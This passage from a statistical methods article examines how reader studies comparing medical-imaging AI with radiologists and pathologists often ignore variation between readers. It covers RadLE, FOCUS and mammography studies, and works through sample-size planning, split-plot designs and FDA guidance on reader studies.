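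False significance matters mainly for claims of superiority. Of the 61 favorable abstracts, 23 called the AI superior, 13 called it "comparable or better", and 25 called it comparable. Low statistical power makes it easier to conclude that the AI is comparable, as it did for CheXNeXt on fibrosis.

Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the 81 studies as having a high risk of bias, most often because of the analysis. The main faults they list are too few participants, participants left out of the analysis, poorly evaluated performance measures and no correction for overfitting. None of these concerns the choice of readers, so 58 is not the number of studies with faulty significance tests. Only 14 studies reported a sample-size calculation. Outsiders can't redo most of the tests because only four studies made their data public.

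### Newer reviews

Reader panels were not much larger in a more recent review, although it covered AI-assisted reading. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies in which clinicians, mostly radiologists, assessed images for cancer with and without AI. The studies had a median of 5.5 readers and about 160 images, and seven had only two readers.

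Some studies had many readers but few positive cases. In one of the 34 studies, twelve junior doctors read 28 CT scans of salivary gland tumors, only six of them malignant, so each missed cancer lowered a reader's sensitivity by 17 percentage points. Another study had 622 MRI examinations but only two radiologists. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System for Mammography*, a Japanese study of AI assistance, used 40 cases, of which 21 were malignant. At a sensitivity of 80%, a single reader's 95% interval would be about ±17 points.

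Only two of the 34 studies gave a confidence interval for the difference between assisted and unassisted reading. Zhao and colleagues therefore had to compare separate pooled estimates, which put sensitivity at about 67% without AI and 79% with it. They concluded that the overall improvement in accuracy was not significant. But comparing separate estimates loses the precision that paired readings provide, so the improvement may be better supported than the comparison suggests.

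All the studies in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, the review of lung nodule detection, had multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) designs. But that term may describe only which readers read which cases, so the significance tests may not have treated the readers as a sample from a larger population.

Cancer studies with external validation seem to use larger panels of clinicians. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* found 40 studies that compared a model with clinicians, with an average of 12 clinicians per model. Without one study that had 109, the average would be about 10, and the median could be lower.

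These reviews report the numbers of readers and images, but not how many significance tests allowed for the choice of readers. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer provide the closest evidence, observing that papers which average sensitivity and specificity almost always base their confidence intervals on the number of cases. Tests that treat readers as fixed are therefore common, but nobody has a reliable figure for how common they are.

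Later reviews can also repeat an overstated result. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* lists the 2017 paper by Rajpurkar and colleagues as one of six "high-quality investigations" and describes it as a study of 112,120 chest X-rays, although the radiologists read only 420 of them.

### Algorithms compared with other algorithms

Better data exist on a related problem, untested claims that one method outperforms another. Christodoulou and colleagues examined 347 papers from a leading medical imaging conference in 2023. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of papers on classification and 10% of papers on segmentation (outlining organs or lesions) tested whether the difference was significant.

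For each paper, the researchers estimated the probability that the top-ranked method was really no better than the runner-up. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. Because the researchers used a prior that favored neither method, the probability is similar to a one-sided p-value. So about 86% of the classification papers would have failed a one-sided test at the 5% level, which does not mean that 86% of their claims were false. In 58% of the classification papers, the probability was above 30%, so the evidence for the top-ranked method was very weak.

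Classification studies came out worse even though their median test set had 500 images, compared with 62 for segmentation. Each image in a classification study contributes only a right or wrong answer, while an outline in a segmentation study gets a graded score based on many pixels. The papers rarely reported how often two methods agreed on the same images, so Christodoulou and colleagues used typical values from other datasets. Using higher or lower values did not change the conclusion.

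This evidence is only analogous to the problem with clinicians, because the conference papers have no human readers. A comparison of two finished algorithms has no population of readers to generalize to, so an analysis that allows only for the choice of cases is correct. The main problem in those papers was that researchers claimed a win on a gap of about one percentage point, usually without a statistical test. CheXNet and similar studies did run a test, but it left out a source of variation. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of the share of claimed wins over clinicians that are false.

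### Recent AI models and small panels

Studies still use the fixed-reader test to compare recent AI models with doctors. The table includes two studies discussed earlier, on dental X-rays and on written radiology reports. The newest study in the table, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *FOCUS*, tested a model that classifies brain tissue from slides frozen during surgery.

| Study | Readers | Test set | The test allows for the choice of | Significant result |
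|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* | 4 radiologists, 4 trainees | 50 cases | Cases | Both groups better than all five AI models |
| Dental X-rays | 2 experts | 438 abnormalities | Patients | One expert better than the best model |
| Bosbach and colleagues | 10 | 23 reports | Cases | ChatGPT better than the readers |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 neuropathologists | 243 slides | Slides | FOCUS better than the readers' average |

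None of the four tests accounts for the choice of readers. The results favor clinicians in two studies and AI in the other two, so the omission is not limited to researchers who want to show that AI wins.

### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* used 50 X-ray, CT and MRI cases that two radiologists had chosen for their difficulty. Each case had a single correct diagnosis, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The four radiologists who read the cases scored 83% on average, and the four trainees scored 45%. Of the five models, all tested in August 2025, GPT-5 scored highest, with 30%.

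The paper reports a Friedman statistic of 336, which is impossible with 50 cases and seven competitors (two groups of readers and five models). The maximum is the number of cases times one less than the number of competitors, which is 50 × 6, or 300. The paper also reports a rescaled version of the statistic as 0.56, which corresponds to 168, exactly half the published figure. These inconsistencies do not affect the overall conclusion, because 168 would still be overwhelming evidence that the competitors differ.

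The other inconsistency matters more. The trainees' overall score is given as 45%, but they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and no average of these scores can be 45%. Weighting them by the number of cases gives 56%. Partly correct answers may have been counted differently in the tables, but the models' overall scores match their scores by type of image.

In November 2025, the same group tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases. Through its web interface, the model scored 51% against the trainees' 45%, a lead of 3 points out of 50. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, called it the first generalist model to surpass the trainees, but reported no significance test. If scores on the same cases have a correlation of 0.4, as in the invented study, the standard error of the gap from case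 sampling alone is about 6 percentage points, the same size as the gap.

The researchers also ran Gemini 3.0 Pro three times through its API, with a setting that allowed more reasoning. It scored 59%, 52% and 60%, an average of 57%. The p-value for this 12-point lead over the trainees would be roughly 0.05 if the analysis treats the four trainees as fixed, and about 0.12 if trainees differ by 8 points and the analysis allows for that. If the trainees' average was really 56%, the web version scored below them and the API version was level with them. Gemini 3.0 Pro was clearly a large improvement on GPT-5's 30%, but the claim about trainees has much less support.

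A second version of the benchmark in 2026 tested 16 models on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The scoring rewards confident correct answers and penalizes confident wrong ones. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone, so the size of their lead depends heavily on the scoring method. The Decoder gives neither the number of radiologists nor a confidence interval.

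AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reports on a study that tested seven models on 95 quiz cases from the 2024 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The researchers described OpenAI's o1 as comparable to expert radiologists after comparing it with two senior radiologists. The model answered 59% of the questions correctly, with a 95% interval of about ±10 points. It would therefore be hard to distinguish from a radiologist who scored 50% or 68%, and two readers' scores give little idea of where most radiologists fall in that range.

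### Six neuropathologists

The FOCUS study used a diagnosis with four levels, from whether the slide shows a tumor down to the tumor's subtype. Liu and colleagues measured how many levels a reader got right before the first mistake. For each slide, they subtracted the six readers' average result from the model's result. They then ran a permutation test.

If the model and the average reader were equally good, each slide's difference would be as likely to favor one as the other. The permutation test therefore reverses the sign of randomly chosen differences many times and counts how often the result is as extreme as the observed one. The p-value was below 0.001 in each of three sets of slides. Every permutation uses the same six readers, so this is strong evidence only about those readers.

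The choice of slides also favours the model in the third of the three test sets. The first set had 100 slides chosen at random, the second had 77 slides whose original reports had expressed uncertainty, and the third had 66 slides on which the diagnosis during surgery had differed from the final one. The researchers therefore chose the third set because a pathologist had apparently got those slides wrong. Other pathologists are likely to find the same slides misleading, whereas nobody chose slides because FOCUS had failed on them. A random-reader analysis would not correct this bias.

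A further test used 102 slides that were hard to classify as lymphoma or another tumor. Surgeons generally don't remove a lymphoma extensively, so mistaking another tumor for lymphoma could lead them to leave in place a tumor that should come out. FOCUS found 96% of the lymphomas, compared with 82% for the three junior readers and 84% for the three senior ones. But only 21 of the 102 slides did not show lymphoma. The model's overall accuracy of 90% implies that it classified about 14 of those 21 correctly, for a specificity of 67% with a 95% interval from roughly 45% to 83%.

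Liu and colleagues also tested whether FOCUS helps pathologists, and reported the change for each reader. In two of the three sets of slides, all six readers reached a greater correct depth on average with the model's help. If the help made no difference and the readers were independent, all six would change in the same direction only about 3% of the time. This calculation treats the readers as a sample, but doesn't account for them all reading the same slides. It also can't separate the model's help from any benefit of seeing the slides a second time, because every reader first read them without help.

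### Panels of 101 and 552 readers

Two mammography studies had far more readers. *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) combined nine datasets from earlier reader studies, with a total of 101 radiologists and 2,652 examinations, 653 of them with cancer. The AI had an AUC of 0.840, and the radiologists averaged 0.814.

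The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.055. Because it includes zero, even this study did not quite show that the AI was better. The paper claimed noninferiority with a margin of 0.05, and the interval supports this because its lower end is well above −0.05. The AI also scored higher than 61% of the individual radiologists, which is more informative than saying only that it matched the average.

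Chen, Taib and colleagues (2023) compared an AI with 552 readers in *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm Using the Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening Scheme*. The scheme is a self-assessment program for people who read mammograms in British breast screening. All 552 had read the same 120 examinations, which included 70 breasts with cancer. The AI's AUC was 0.93 and the readers' average was 0.88, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15).

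Almost all of that uncertainty came from the cases rather than the choice of readers. Even if readers' true AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.05, the choice of readers would add a standard error of only 0.002 to an average over 552 of them. At the developer's threshold, the AI found 84% of the cancers and the readers found 90%, a difference that was not significant either. The AI's specificity was significantly higher, at 89% compared with 76%. This gap was larger than the gap in sensitivity, and there were more than twice as many breasts without cancer as with it.

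The two studies also show that the true differences may be small. The AI and the average radiologist differed by only 0.026, so either could easily come out ahead in a comparison with four radiologists. A large and significant lead for the AI over such a small panel would probably be an overestimate.

### What a faulty test leaves open

A test that leaves out reader variation understates the p-value for a claim about clinicians in general, but the AI's true advantage could still be as large as the reported one, or larger. The 26% error rate applies only to comparisons in which no true difference exists. Nobody knows how many published comparisons are of that kind, so the rate cannot be read as the share of published wins that are false.

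For a particular study, it is more useful to estimate how much readers would have to differ for the result to lose significance. The table gives these estimates for *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* and FOCUS, calculated by the subtraction method, again with a correlation of 0.4 between scores on the same cases. The FOCUS rows use the 100 randomly chosen slides and accuracy at the third level of the diagnosis, which names the tumor's family.

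| Comparison | Scores | Lead (points) | Standard deviation between readers at which significance is lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trainees over GPT-5 | 45% and 30% | 15 | 8 |
| Four radiologists over GPT-5 | 83% and 30% | 53 | None possible |
| FOCUS over the three senior readers | 86% and 72% | 14 | 6.5 |
| FOCUS over all six readers | 86% and 63% | 23 | 22 within each level of experience |

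The radiologists' lead over GPT-5 would remain significant even if their four scores varied as much as an average of 83% allows, with three at 100% and one at 32%. The trainees' lead is borderline significant if 45% is the correct figure for their average, and stronger if the correct figure is 56%.

FOCUS's lead over the whole panel also remains significant under any plausible amount of variation between readers. But the researchers chose to make half the panel junior, and the junior readers' average of 53% accounts for much of the gap. Against the senior readers alone, the p-value would be about 0.08 if senior neuropathologists differ by 8 points. FOCUS may well be better than senior neuropathologists at this task, since the best estimate is still a 14-point lead, but three senior readers are too few to establish it.

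## How many readers and cases a claim of superiority needs

Before a study begins, researchers can work out how large a lead it could detect. The variance of the difference between the AI and the readers' average has a reader part, σ_R²/J, and a case part, V. For sensitivity, if any two of the scores have a correlation of ρ, the case part is

V = (1 − ρ) × p(1 − p)/n × (1 + 1/J)

where p is the sensitivity, n the number of positive cases and J the number of readers. The square root of the total is the standard error. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power). With only 3 degrees of freedom, it has to be about 4.3.

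### The smallest detectable difference

The table gives the true lead, in percentage points, that a random-reader test would detect 80% of the time. As in the invented study, it assumes a sensitivity of 80%, a standard deviation of 8 points between readers and a correlation of 0.4. The degrees of freedom follow Hillis's method.

| Readers | 30 positive cases | 60 | 120 | 240 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
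| 4 | 22 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 8 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 16 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 32 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The largest entries are rough, and the first is impossible in practice, since nothing can beat an average of 80% by 22 points.

If the standard deviation of sensitivity between experts is 8 points, a study with four readers cannot reliably detect a difference in sensitivity smaller than about 17 points, even with unlimited cases. The reader part of the standard error is 8/√4, or 4 points, and a typical 95% interval would still be ±13 points, because the study must estimate the spread between readers from only four people. Half the studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed had four experts or fewer, so the same limit or a higher one would apply to them.

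To detect a 10-point lead, eight readers would need about 410 positive cases, sixteen would need 120, and 32 would need about 90. That makes about 3,300, 1,920 and 2,900 readings of positive cases, so the panel of sixteen needs the fewest. A claim about specificity needs its own calculation, with healthy cases in place of positive ones.

When AUCs vary little between readers, adding cases can help more than adding readers. With the variances from the nine mammography radiologists, a study with four readers and 200 cases could detect an AUC difference as small as 0.096. Increasing the panel to 32 readers would lower that only to 0.086, while increasing the test set to 800 cases would lower it to 0.056. No single number of readers is therefore right for every study.

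Even studies designed for several readers tend to have small panels. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a 2014 systematic review, found a median of six readers per study (range 2 to 258).

### Pilot data and sample-size programs

The calculation's accuracy depends on its variance estimates, which researchers usually take from a small pilot study. A pilot estimates the variation between cases reasonably well, but the variation between readers poorly. If three pilot readers have an observed standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2 to 25 points. With ten readers and the same observed value, it would run from about 3 to 7. It is safer to take the reader variance from a published study in which a large panel did a similar task, and to repeat the calculation with a higher value.

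A larger panel also makes the plan less sensitive to a wrong guess about how much readers differ. If they differ by 12 points instead of the assumed 8, the smallest difference that a study with 16 readers and 120 positive cases can detect rises from 10 points to 12. With four readers, it rises from 17 points to 25.

Hillis and Schartz wrote a free program that calculates how many cases a comparison of two kinds of image needs for each number of readers. The user enters the variances and covariances from a pilot, the smallest difference worth detecting and the desired power. For an AUC difference of 0.05 and variances like those in the aorta study, eight readers need 134 cases, six need 170 and five need 213. With three readers, 2,000 cases would not be enough.

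These totals are for the same mix of sick and healthy patients as in the pilot, so 84 of the 213 cases have a tear. A study that recruited 213 patients from routine practice, where few have a tear, would have far less power than the program calculated.

A planner can use the program for a standalone comparison by working with the differences between each reader's score and the algorithm's. The planner enters half of σ_R² as the "test-by-reader" variance, half of Var as the error variance and half of the differences' Cov2 as Cov2, and sets Cov1 and Cov3 to zero. The program's formula then reduces to the one for a single algorithm and a panel. Entering the test-by-reader variance from an ordinary study of two kinds of image would usually make the panel too small, because much of the variation in skill between readers cancels out in such a study.

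The user must also choose the difference to plan for. Hillis and Schartz recommend the smallest difference that would matter clinically, and generally advise against using the pilot's estimate. A pilot's estimate is likely to be too large if researchers decided to run the full study because that estimate was large. If a difference of 0.03 matters but the budget only allows a study sized for 0.05, the study will often miss real differences between 0.03 and 0.05.

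### Giving readers different cases

In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case. This design gives the most power for a given number of cases, but each additional reading of the same case adds less new information. In a split-plot study, the researchers divide the readers and cases into groups, and each group of readers reads only its own cases. The algorithm can still process every case with almost no extra effort.

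With G groups of equal size, the factor (1 + 1/J) in the case variance becomes (1 + G/J), and the reader part doesn't change. The next table applies this to 16 readers under the same assumptions.

| Design | Positive cases in total | Positive cases per reader | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All read the same cases | 60 | 60 | 4.6 |
| All read the same cases | 240 | 240 | 2.9 |
| Four groups of four readers | 240 | 60 | 3.0 |

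The split-plot study needs a quarter of the reading that the large crossed one does and is nearly as precise. It saves effort when cases with a known diagnosis are plentiful and expert time is scarce. For a rare disease with only 60 proven cases, splitting them into four groups would leave each reader with 15 and raise the standard error from 4.6 points to 4.9.

Gallas gives an example from the VIPER mammography experiments, in which 20 radiologists worked in four groups. In one experiment, each radiologist read 154 of the 308 healthy cases, and the standard error of specificity was 0.040. In a crossed design, with all 20 reading all 308, it would have been 0.039. Splitting the cases also allowed the experiment to include 80 cancers instead of 30, although each radiologist read only 20 of them. The standard error of sensitivity was 0.038, compared with 0.056 for the crossed design.

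As rules of thumb, Gallas suggests at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases per reader to measure each reader's performance, and at least three readers per case to measure how readers vary. These are minimums for estimating the variances, and a study that meets them can still be much too small to show superiority.

### Sizing the MRI study

*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* shows how a sizing plan works in practice and how much it can depend on a pilot. The FDA researchers wanted to show that an algorithm was about as good as people at telling a short line from a pair of dots in simulated brain scans, so that it could stand in for them when testing AI-reconstructed images. They defined "about as good" as a difference of less than 0.1 in the proportion of correct answers.

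In the pilot, three readers judged the same 50 pairs of images and got 93.3% right. The algorithm got 88% right on 4,000 pairs, a difference of 0.053. The researchers planned four tests, for two reconstruction methods at two scanning speeds, so they divided the 5% significance level by four, which raised the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.5. The interval around a difference of 0.053 would stay within 0.1 if the standard error was below

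(0.1 − 0.053)/2.5 = 0.0187

They aimed for 0.0155 to be safe. Their formula predicted that four readers would reach that target with about 630 pairs of images, which they rounded up to 640. Each reader judged a separate set of 160 pairs in each of the four tests.

The target is less strict than it looks. If the true difference were 0.053, a standard error of 0.0187 would give only a 50% chance of passing a test, because the end of the interval would on average fall at the margin. A standard error of 0.0155 would raise that chance to about 70% for each test, but the chance of passing all four would be lower.

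The plan formally accounts for variation in the choice of readers, the images they see and the separate images used to score the algorithm. But the three pilot readers had very similar scores, and the published figures imply a standard deviation between readers of only about 1 percentage point. Three readers are too few to rule out a true standard deviation above about 2.3 points, which would push the standard error past even the looser limit of 0.0187. The plan also leaves out changes in the algorithm's performance if it were retrained, and it can't cover differences between the trained non-physicians who took part and radiologists, or between simulated and real scans.

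In the main study, the algorithm did better than the readers in all four tests, after doing worse in the pilot. The differences ranged from 0.003 to 0.065, and every published interval stayed within the 0.1 margin, though two reached 0.095. If these are 95% intervals, as the paper labels them, widening them to the stricter confidence level in the plan would put those two slightly beyond the margin, so the evidence of similarity is weaker than passing all four tests suggests.

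### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's guidance on reader studies, *Clinical Performance Assessment*, dates from 2012 and was last updated on September 28, 2022. The agency's website lists it as final. It covers software that marks possible abnormalities for a clinician to check, and its recommendations are not legally binding.

The FDA asks manufacturers to justify the numbers of readers and cases statistically and clinically, but its guidance sets no minimum number of readers. It also asks them to fix the hypotheses, analysis and criteria for success before the study starts. Confidence intervals should account for variation among readers and cases, and for uncertainty in the reference diagnosis where appropriate. The FDA warns that a few readers with similar training, such as colleagues from one clinic, may not represent the people who will use the device. The clinicians who set the reference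 diagnosis should not also serve as readers, which would rule out CheXNet's method of scoring radiologists against one another.

These studies usually compare clinicians who use the software with clinicians who don't. A companion guidance from the same date covers what the FDA calls standalone tests, in which the manufacturer compares the software with the reference diagnosis rather than with clinicians and, if possible, with a similar device already on the market, using the same cases. The test needs enough cases to support every claim the manufacturer makes, including claims about subgroups. The FDA discourages reusing a test set, because developers may end up tuning the software to it, and suggests resampling the expert panel when the reference diagnosis is a matter of opinion.

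Passing such a standalone test is therefore no evidence that a product beats clinicians. A company that wants to claim this needs a study that includes clinicians. The FDA's principles for reader studies are a sensible standard, even where the guidance doesn't strictly apply.

The FDA's broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from January 2025, takes a similar approach. The FDA says reader studies typically provide the main evidence for imaging software that helps clinicians decide, while standalone performance may matter more for software that works more autonomously. It also asks sponsors to justify their sample size and, when there are several tests, to control the overall type I error rate. An FDA agenda placed the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance.

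In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology software from premarket review, partly because of concerns about variable performance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the petition covered four types of device, including software for detection, diagnosis and triage.

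### When only a few readers are available

Expert time often limits how many readers and cases a study can include. Sixteen radiologists reading 120 positive and 120 healthy cases make 3,840 readings. At two minutes each, that is 128 hours of work, or eight hours per radiologist. The VIPER researchers needed 20 readers for each of five experiments, but found it hard to recruit 100 radiologists, so they used 42, many of them more than once.

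With two or three readers, the simplest approach is to use the fixed-reader analysis that Hillis and Schartz recommend and claim superiority only over those readers. This analysis can show whether a larger study is worth the money. But the restriction has to appear in the title or abstract, where most people will see the claim, as in "The system outperformed three radiologists at our hospital".

Publishing each reader's score takes almost no extra work, and publishing the readers' answers for each case is more useful because others can then run a random-reader test or combine the data with later studies. In the invented setting with 60 positive cases, the gap between the AI and a single reader has a 95% interval of about ±11 points, so separate significance tests for each reader would have little statistical power. Researchers would also be tempted to emphasize the readers whom the AI beat.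 Some clinicians may agree to take part only if nobody can identify them, and anonymity is difficult to protect when a paper lists each reader's hospital and years of experience.

A paper that discusses clinicians in general should report a random-reader interval beside the fixed-reader one. With four readers, the random-reader interval is wide but still informative. In the invented study with 75 positive cases, it runs from −4 to 22 points, which rules out a large disadvantage for the AI. With two readers and 60 positive cases, a typical interval would be about ±33 points, which rules out almost nothing. Its main use may be to show that the test assumes two readers can represent a profession. Omitting such an interval because journals or sponsors may dislike it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

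Another option is to test for noninferiority, which requires showing only that the AI is not worse than the readers by more than a set margin. Researchers can calculate the sample size the same way as for superiority, but with the expected advantage plus the margin as the difference to detect. In an example from Hillis and Schartz, a noninferiority test with an expected AUC advantage of 0.02 and a margin of 0.03 requires the same numbers of readers and cases as a superiority test for a difference of 0.05.

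Noninferiority is often enough for a practical decision, for instance if the AI is cheaper or faster than a second human reader. But a study with few readers can show it only with a wide margin. If the AI and the average reader have the same true sensitivity, the first table also gives the smallest margin for which the study has 80% power. With 120 positive cases, that margin is 10 percentage points for sixteen readers and 17 for four, and few patients would accept a test that might miss 17 more of every 100 cancers.

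Researchers must set the margin before seeing the data, based on the harm that a loss of accuracy would cause. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* defended its margin of 0.1 by citing another study whose readers had AUCs from 0.631 to 0.905. That argument may be adequate for a tool that compares image quality, but it would be a poor one for a diagnostic system because it would allow a larger margin where clinicians disagree more. Specialties with the least consistent readers would then get the least demanding tests.

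Researchers can also estimate the share of clinicians whom the system would outperform, as in the studies that put it at 61% of 101 radiologists and 78% of 227. This share is easier to interpret than a difference from the average, and it shows that some clinicians may be better than the AI. With few readers, though, the estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. If the AI beats all four members of a panel, the 95% interval for the share runs from 40% to 100%. Excluding 50% from the interval takes at least six readers, and with six the AI would have to beat them all.

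Even those intervals are too narrow, because they ignore chance variation in the set of cases that all the readers interpret. Measurement error also biases the estimated share of readers the AI outperforms towards 50%. If the AI's true sensitivity is one standard deviation above the readers' average, it outperforms 84% of them, but the estimate would average about 79% in a study with 60 positive cases and 76% in one with 30. Adjusting each reader's score towards the mean before ranking, as Agarwal and colleagues did, reduces this bias, but it requires a good estimate of the reader variance and therefore a large panel.

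### Recruiting readers who represent a population

The formulas treat readers as independent draws from a population, but most studies recruit colleagues and volunteers. Colleagues may share training, habits and thresholds. Suppose a quarter of the variance between readers in the invented study is due to differences between hospitals. With eight readers from one hospital, the choice of readers alone would give their average a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 for eight readers from eight hospitals. Even four readers from four hospitals would have a smaller standard error than the eight colleagues, 4.0 points. A study can't estimate this extra error from the scores of readers at a single hospital, because whatever they have in common doesn't show up as a difference between them.

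Researchers can do better by first naming the population, such as radiologists who read screening mammograms in one country, then inviting people at random from a professional register and reporting how many declined. If experience matters, they can recruit fixed numbers of junior and senior readers and weight the two groups by their shares of the profession. An unweighted average over a panel that is half junior, like the one in the FOCUS study, describes the profession only if half the profession is junior.

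Inviting readers at random is slower and more expensive than asking colleagues, and those who accept may still be unusually interested in AI or confident in their own skill. Spreading a small panel over several hospitals is much cheaper. For a fixed number of readings, a split-plot design also lets more clinicians take part for less time each, which may persuade some who would refuse a full day of reading.
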